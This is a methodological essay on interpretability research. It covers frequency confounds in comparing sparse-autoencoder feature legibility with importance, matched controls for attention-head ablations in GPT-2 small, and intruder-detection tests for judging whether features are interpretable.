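Suppose an SAE has 100 common features, of which 80 are important, and 100 rare features, of which 20 are important. Explanations work for 40% of the common features and 80% of the rare ones, regardless of importance. The table shows how many features are legible in each group.

| | Important | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Rare | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
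| All features | 48 of 100 (48%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Across the whole SAE, important features are 24 percentage points less likely to be legible, but within each frequency band the difference is zero. The overall gap arises because most important features are common, and common features are harder to describe. These data therefore give no reason to think that networks do their important work in ways people can't describe, although the bottom row alone might suggest it.

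The bands have to be narrow. If the "common" band ran from 0.1% to 10% of tokens, some features in it would fire 100 times as often as others, and the same problem could reappear inside the band. Zhang and Wang checked their matching by measuring how much the two groups still differed in frequency. Their main method reduced the difference from 0.715 to 0.080 standard deviations.

Each frequency band also needs both important and unimportant features. If all the common features were important and none of the rare ones were, we couldn't compare important features with unimportant ones within either band, and no statistical adjustment could separate importance from frequency.

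Comparing within bands takes a lot of features. With the 200 in this example, the 95% interval for the average difference within bands would extend about 15 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the researchers would need about 4,000 features. They would need fewer features if they used a score with many possible values instead of a "legible" or "not legible" label, but detecting differences as small as those in Zhang and Wang's study would still require a large sample.

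### When to adjust for frequency

Adjusting for firing frequency is not always right, because average importance is firing frequency times the average effect when active. Suppose a feature counts as important if removing it raises the loss by at least 0.001 per token on average. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens must then have an average effect of at least 0.01 when active, while one that fires on 0.1% of tokens must have an average effect of at least 1.

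Comparing features that fire equally often removes this difference, because within a very narrow frequency band, ranking features by average effect gives the same order as ranking them by effect when active. The adjusted comparison therefore tests whether legible features do more each time they fire, while the unadjusted one tests whether they do more for the model overall. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, which someone would be doing if they used one comparison to answer the other question.

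A team deciding which features to keep in a smaller model, or checking how well its labels cover the features the model relies on most, should use the unadjusted average. In the worked example, more than half of the important features lack a good explanation, and for either purpose it doesn't matter that frequency is the reason.

A researcher testing whether easily described features have a special role in the model should measure each feature's importance by its effect when active. This measure doesn't depend on how often the feature fires, but the explanation score still can, so the researcher should also compare features within frequency bands. For explaining a single output, the relevant measure is a feature's effect on that output, however rarely the feature fires elsewhere.

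Controlling for activation size raises the same problem. Noël recommends reporting effects per unit of removed vector length, because comparisons otherwise mix large edits with small ones. But if legible features matter because they fire strongly, dividing by size removes the reason they matter. Reporting effects with and without this adjustment would show how much of the relation between legibility and importance depends on size.

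Comparisons between edits can also depend on how the size of an edit is measured. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) studied a model of brain-wave recordings. Filtering out alpha waves changed the firing rates of SAE features 7.33 times as much, on average, as a sham edit did. When both edits distorted the recordings equally, the ratio was 1.42. Dividing the original effects by the spectral energy removed gave a ratio of 0.28, meaning that the sham edit had the larger effect per unit of energy removed.

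Frequency may also be one way that simplicity leads to importance. If simple concepts appear more often in text, their features may fire more often and so have larger average effects, and adjusting for frequency would hide this. Measurements on a finished model can't settle the question, but changing the training could. Researchers could make the same concept common in one training set and rare in another, or change legibility directly, as Leavitt and Morcos did with class selectivity.

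### Matched controls for attention heads

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied several of these controls to GPT-2 small and found that an existing program for ablating attention heads removed parts of many heads' contributions instead of one head's. Each head in a layer produces its own block of numbers, and a matrix called the output projection then mixes the blocks together. The program set a block to zero after the mixing, when it should have set the head's block to zero before it.

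Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Researchers who used the faulty measurements might miss even a strong relation between legibility and importance.

The main task was to copy a word. The model read four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. It got 99.5% of 200 examples right, but none right on a second task, simple addition. Accuracy couldn't show damage on the addition task because it was already zero. On the copying task, accuracy wouldn't change if the model became less confident but still ranked the right word first.

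Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. An ablation could reduce that to 30% without changing the model's first choice.

Huang used half of the copying examples to find the five heads whose removal did the most damage and the other half to measure their effects. Without this split, some heads could have made the list by luck, and their effects would have looked too large. On the second half, removing one of the five lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974).

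Huang then compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five, whose average effect was 0.029. Another 1,000 sets had the same number of heads from each layer as the original five but included none of them, and their average effect was 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets matched the effect of the original five, so that effect was not just a result of which layers the heads were in.

The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was weaker. Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying and got a difference of 0.139. About 8% of random sets had at least as large a difference. In a larger run with 500 examples of each task, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, so removing them may disrupt many tasks. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the difference was 0.492 and no random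 set matched it.

Huang matched heads by layer but not by output size, so the five heads may have stood out because their outputs were large. All the copying examples followed one template, so the stable ranking may not hold on ordinary text. Huang used only zero-ablation, which can insert false information, and did not label the heads. To study legibility, researchers would need to add explanation scores and match heads on output size.

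### Finding the odd one out

A low explanation score can mean that a feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer missed the pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this ambiguity with intruder detection, in which a person or language model has to pick the one text passage in five that doesn't activate the feature. Jedryszek and Crook also used this odd-one-out test on proteins.

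The experiment used features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each question contained four passages that activated the feature being tested and an intruder that activated some other feature but not that one, all 32 tokens long. The four activating passages came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the final score averaged the results over all ten parts. A feature therefore couldn't get a high score just because its strongest examples were clear.

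The activating tokens were marked. In the intruder, random tokens were marked, and their number was the average number of marked tokens in the activating passages, rounded down.

The researchers tried the task themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.85, Pearson correlation 0.84). People generally did better than the model, so it was probably not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

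The same human results correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Intruder detection has an advantage in this comparison because the people and the model did the same task. The researchers did the human ratings themselves and usually saw only 10 to 20 questions per feature. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's.

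The choice of judge still matters. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27%, and its correlation with the human scores was 0.64. A method that uses much less compute, checking whether a small text model gives activating passages similar numerical representations, had a correlation of only 0.48.

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. In this version, all five passages activated the feature, but four came from one tenth of the feature's activation range and the fifth came from another. When the four came from the strongest tenth and the fifth from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. If most features only marked whether a single concept was present, the model should have done little better than the 20% expected from guessing. A score based only on whether a feature fires can therefore miss part of what its activation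 represents.

In the proposed study, intruder detection would help explain low explanation scores. If important features scored lower than unimportant ones on explanations but equally well on intruder detection, the problem would more likely be the explanations than the features. If important features scored lower on both, they would probably have less recognisable patterns. Some features would be exceptions, such as those whose meaning is consistent only within one document, which would fail both tests when the passages come from different documents.

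The test needs its own controls. Real activations sometimes cover several neighbouring tokens, while randomly placed marks usually don't, so a judge might find the intruder from the marks alone. Researchers could check this by testing whether a rule that uses only the marks can find it too. Jedryszek and Crook's protein test depended largely on which amino acid was highlighted, and they recommend choosing intruders that share this cue with the real examples. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't", the intruder would be a passage with "stop" in some other context.

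Features with known meanings are also useful for checking the judge. Jedryszek and Crook tried their test on 20 amino-acid features that a working judge should have recognised easily. The test succeeded only 17% of the time because the judge's answers were limited to 16 tokens. Raising the limit to 512 increased accuracy to 97%. Without this check, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of the token limit for a lack of legible features.

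### Results that would support each claim

Claim (a), that explanation scores rise with importance, would gain support if important features scored higher in a random sample weighted to represent the whole SAE. The advantage should appear for real explanations but not for borrowed ones, and it should recur across seeds and corpora. If it also appeared within bands, with importance measured as a feature's effect when active, firing frequency and activation size would be unlikely to explain it. If important features scored the same or lower, that would count against (a), provided the scores were reliable and the sample was large enough to detect a usefully large positive difference.

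Claim (b), that scores and importance both depend on activation statistics, predicts the pattern in the worked example, where a clear overall difference disappears within bands. The overall difference could also be positive. If explanations worked for 80% of the common features and 40% of the rare ones, important features would be legible 72% of the time and unimportant ones 48%, again with no difference within either band. If a difference stayed about the same within narrow bands, these statistics would not explain it.

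Testing claim (c), that a pattern among labelled components may not hold for the rest, requires comparing two groups of features. The first would fire often enough to pass a standard filter, such as 200 examples in 10 million tokens, while the second could be scored only after researchers searched for more suitable text. If legibility and importance were related differently in the second group, that would support (c). Because the second group also fires less often in ordinary text, researchers should repeat the comparison on text where both groups fire equally often. If the difference then disappeared, frequency would be the likely cause, which would favour (b). If it remained, the standard filter would be excluding features that differ in some other way.
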